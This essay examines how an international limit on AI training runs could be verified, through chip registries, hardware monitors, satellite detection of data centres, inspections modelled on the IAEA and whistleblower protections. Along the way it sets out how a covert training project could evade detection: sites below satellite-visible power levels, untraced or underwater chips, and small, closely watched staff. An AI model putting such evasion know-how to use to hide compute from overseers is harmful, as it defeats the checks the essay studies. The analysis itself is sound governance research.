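Shavit therefore adds a directory of chip owners, in effect a chip registry, and would monitor the supply chain to prevent anyone from stockpiling untracked chips. If the directory shows that the developer bought 40,000 chips, the inspector can ask for the logs of all 40,000. The scheme would still not cover chips sold before it began or training runs too small for it to detect.

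The scheme also needs chips that keep accurate logs even when their owner doesn't want them to. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough. They mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security modules from a laptop in 2020. By their figures, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

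Their alternative is to attach separate devices to the chips. A power meter, for example, could show that a data centre had used much more electricity than its declared work required. These devices can be fitted to existing chips, though millions might be needed, and several methods for analysing their readings still have unsolved problems. They also depend on a directory, because inspectors can't have a meter attached to a chip they don't know exists.

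### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, one chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations,

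where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A forbidden run would therefore need

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A registrar could easily notice a company buying 32,000 H100s, but a developer with better chips or more time would need fewer. Epoch AI estimates that the 5.9 million chips NVIDIA will produce in 2026 have the computing power of 23 million H100s, so an average new chip is equivalent to roughly four H100s. This comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, and the gain in a real training run may be smaller.

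| How the developer trains | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| H100s for 90 days | 32,000 |
| H100s for a year | 7,900 |
| Chips four times as fast, for 90 days | 8,000 |
| Chips four times as fast, for a year | 2,000 |
| The same, with methods that need a quarter of the operations | 500 |

Five hundred chips would fill about 63 ordinary servers. The last row also shows that with training methods four times as efficient, the developer gets an equally capable model from 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the limit. Governments that wanted to prevent developers from reaching that level of capability, and not just from doing large training runs, would have to keep lowering the limit and tracking smaller groups of chips.

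Existing proposals differ widely on where the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, only four of which set a limit on training. Two forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations, one forbids runs above 10²⁵, and the strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, forbids runs above 10²⁴.

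Lowering the limit on training makes a hidden site much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, enough to require large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The next table applies their power figure to a 90-day run on H100s.

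| Limit on one run | H100s needed | Approximate power | Could satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | No |

The developer who trains for a year on 7,900 H100s would use about 8 megawatts, just below the level at which the satellite search stopped working. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units and uses no more electricity than many mid-sized businesses. Chip purchase records would be one of the few ways left to find such a site.

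### Chips and work that the records would miss

An American registry would not cover chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined theoretical computing power of 880,000 H100s. This is less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's output but enough for 27 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Huawei's less mature software would reduce the chips' performance in practice.

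An agreement that included China could send inspectors to the few factories that make AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is among the works that propose such inspections. Counting high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI identifies as the main constraint on Huawei's production, would be less complete. It would miss the 750,000 chips, half of Huawei's expected output this year, that probably use a different kind of memory.

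Chips already sold are a larger gap. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of it, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so a registrar could account for most of it quickly. The rest would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect that much of the rest could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

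Researchers know much less about where the chips are. A search of public sources identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, although it covered just the largest sites. A treaty would need both facts, since an inspector cannot visit a company's chips without an address. For old chips that are found, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests changing the firmware so that they are useful only for running finished models.

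Rented chips pose a different problem because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. An ownership register might therefore list a cloud company that has never trained a model and omit the developer that rents its chips, unless the cloud company also had to check its customers. Only two of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks.

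Some dangerous work needs too few chips for these records to be much use. Developers can train a finished model further to give it a new ability, at a small fraction of the original cost. The draft treaty would limit this further training to 10²³ operations, which 32 H100s can perform in 90 days. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips with the computing power of 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers.

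Research into better training methods may need even less hardware, and it makes the limits go out of date. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on the research itself, some aimed at declared chips and others at covert projects. Monitoring declared chips cannot rule out the same research in a secret cluster.

### What nuclear inspectors can teach

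Nuclear arms control is the usual model for checking such an agreement. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that inspectors in both fields are likely to face similar tasks. They have to count items that also have peaceful uses across an entire country, check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and expect well-funded cheating. The main difference Baker identifies is political. States have accepted expensive and intrusive checks on nuclear weapons but are probably less willing to accept them for AI, which they treat as a fairly low security priority. Baker expects that difference to shrink if the dangers of AI become more pressing.

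The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, watches them with cameras, studies satellite images and takes environmental samples, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The accounts resemble a chip registry, and the visits resemble chip inspections. Environmental sampling has no good equivalent, because training a model leaves no residue like the particles that enriching uranium can leave, which inspectors pick up with a cloth.

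Nuclear inspectors also have a stable target. The IAEA plans its checks around the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb requires, and that amount has not changed much in decades. The equivalent figure for AI could fall from 32,000 chips to 500 within a few years.

The IAEA has already faced a problem like that of the undeclared 32,000 chips. During the 1980s, it inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside them. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since given the agency wider rights to information and access, partly so that it can look for undeclared activities.

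The draft treaty would likewise allow challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites, even ones not on any list. Inspectors could start visits with today's technology, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also need a reason to choose one building over another. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. If a state refuses a visit, the other parties can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

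Baker and colleagues would combine six sources of evidence. Three are technical: features built into chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which rely on people. They think each source could eventually provide meaningful evidence alone, but only the ones that rely on people are nearly ready. To detect hidden sites, they would also check a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. A chip registry would supply the list for that sample. The registry would help even if a developer spread its training over many small sites, which satellites might never detect.

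Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues discuss checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). They caution that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. That is a serious omission for a registry, because neither government is likely to rely on the other's list of chips if nobody else has checked it.

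### Why anyone would report a state's secret project

An employee who reports a smuggler can hope for a share of the fine, but one who reports a secret government project is unlikely to get a reward this way, because a court probably won't collect a fine from the state. The draft treaty suggests fear as another motive, since people who work on a forbidden AI project may be afraid of what they are building and are better placed than most to understand the danger.

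People have reported secret weapons out of fear before. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, described the country's weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A researcher who reported a secret AI project would have to expect similar or worse treatment, and relatives who stayed behind might also suffer.

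States could offer whistleblowers money, but the notes to the draft treaty warn that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A government that saw rewards as bribery might refuse to sign or treat every inspector as a recruiter of spies. Informants would probably value resettlement with their families more than cash, but offering it would provoke the same objection.

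Baker and colleagues describe a programme that the inspected state would accept in advance. Employees would be allowed to see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told the inspectors. Otherwise, an engineer might know that a building holds 5,000 chips but not that the official declaration says 2,000. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly and in person. If everyone has a meeting, a supervisor cannot identify an informant by seeing who asked for one. Inspectors would keep their questions within an agreed scope to avoid exposing unrelated secrets.

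Such a programme works best at declared sites. Staff at a secret site would not be on the inspectors' list, just as their chips would not be in the registry. Some proposals would therefore monitor where AI researchers work, so that inspectors could ask why, for example, 40 specialists had left a declared laboratory in the same month. This monitoring would intrude heavily on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong.

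Large projects are harder to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model names 287 contributors, by Baker and colleagues' count. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94 per cent.

A state would not choose its staff at random, though. If it picked 30 people it trusted and watched them closely, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report would drop to 3 per cent. Both calculations assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful when they share loyalties and guards.

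As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret project will also need fewer human researchers, so fewer people may know about it, though somebody will still have to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues mention that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A state could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the cheating.

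Hiding a project can also create informants. A state might put its chips under the sea to hide them from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats it as uncertain whether anyone could do this at the scale needed to train a leading model. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built underwater data centres, so the state might have to hire one of them, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

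### What protection AI employees could get

The main American proposal covers employees of AI companies and does not depend on a treaty. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would bar employers from punishing people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". A violation can be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part matters because much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

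Under the bill described in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill thus covers people who report only to a manager, whom the Stop Stealing our Chips Act might leave unprotected, but it offers no reward. It was still in its Senate committee in early June 2026.

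The bill also responds to severance terms and non-disclosure agreements that AI companies have allegedly used, and that make current and former staff afraid to approach the government, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two groups signed a letter supporting the bill.

These protections could help enforce a training limit inside the United States. If Congress wrote the limit into federal law, employees could safely report violations of it. An engineer would know how long a run had lasted and how many chips it had used, neither of which the registry would show. The bill would do much less to help enforce an international agreement. A report to a foreign inspector falls outside the channels listed above, and American employment law cannot protect an engineer in Shenzhen. A secret American government project would probably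 be classified, so its staff could face prosecution for telling an inspector about it.

### A foundation or an illusion of control

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chips' locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and five include whistleblower protection. Supporters of a registry see it as the base of any agreement because the other checks need a list of chips to start from. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* puts the question of who owns the chips before that of what they are doing. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to coordinate compute governance, similarly aims to track chips in order to identify everyone able to train highly capable models.

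Koopmanschap and Barten give a better reason to start early. If every new chip enters the records when it is made, governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Each year without a registry adds millions of chips that somebody would later have to trace.

The same study also gives the strongest argument against relying on the records, which is that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 32,000 H100s, which is well within that range.

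A registry can therefore be nearly complete and still miss a violation of a training limit. The world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026, plus NVIDIA's expected output for the year, has the computing power of about 38 million H100s. A registry that accounted for 99.9 per cent of this would be a great success for export control, but the missing 0.1 per cent would equal 38,000 H100s, enough for a forbidden training run if one party held them all. A government that trusted the registry might cut its spending on intelligence, or agree to restrain its own developers while a rival went ahead with such a run.

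In 2023, some supporters of compute governance were already thinking about what would come after it. Lennart Heim, who later co-wrote Sastry and colleagues' paper, gave an interview that year titled *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*.

The strength of the critics' case depends heavily on how high the limit is. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take 320,000 H100s and as much electricity as a small city uses. Purchase records, satellites and informants would each have a good chance of exposing that. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ would take only 40 servers, and a registry that started with millions of untraced chips could not rule that out. Ownership records could help verify a high limit for some years, but governments would have to expect the records to become less useful as chips and training methods improved.

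The registrar could reduce the danger of false confidence by publishing, alongside the number of registered chips, estimates of how many were unaccounted for and how many forbidden runs those chips could perform. If the million chips left over in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days.
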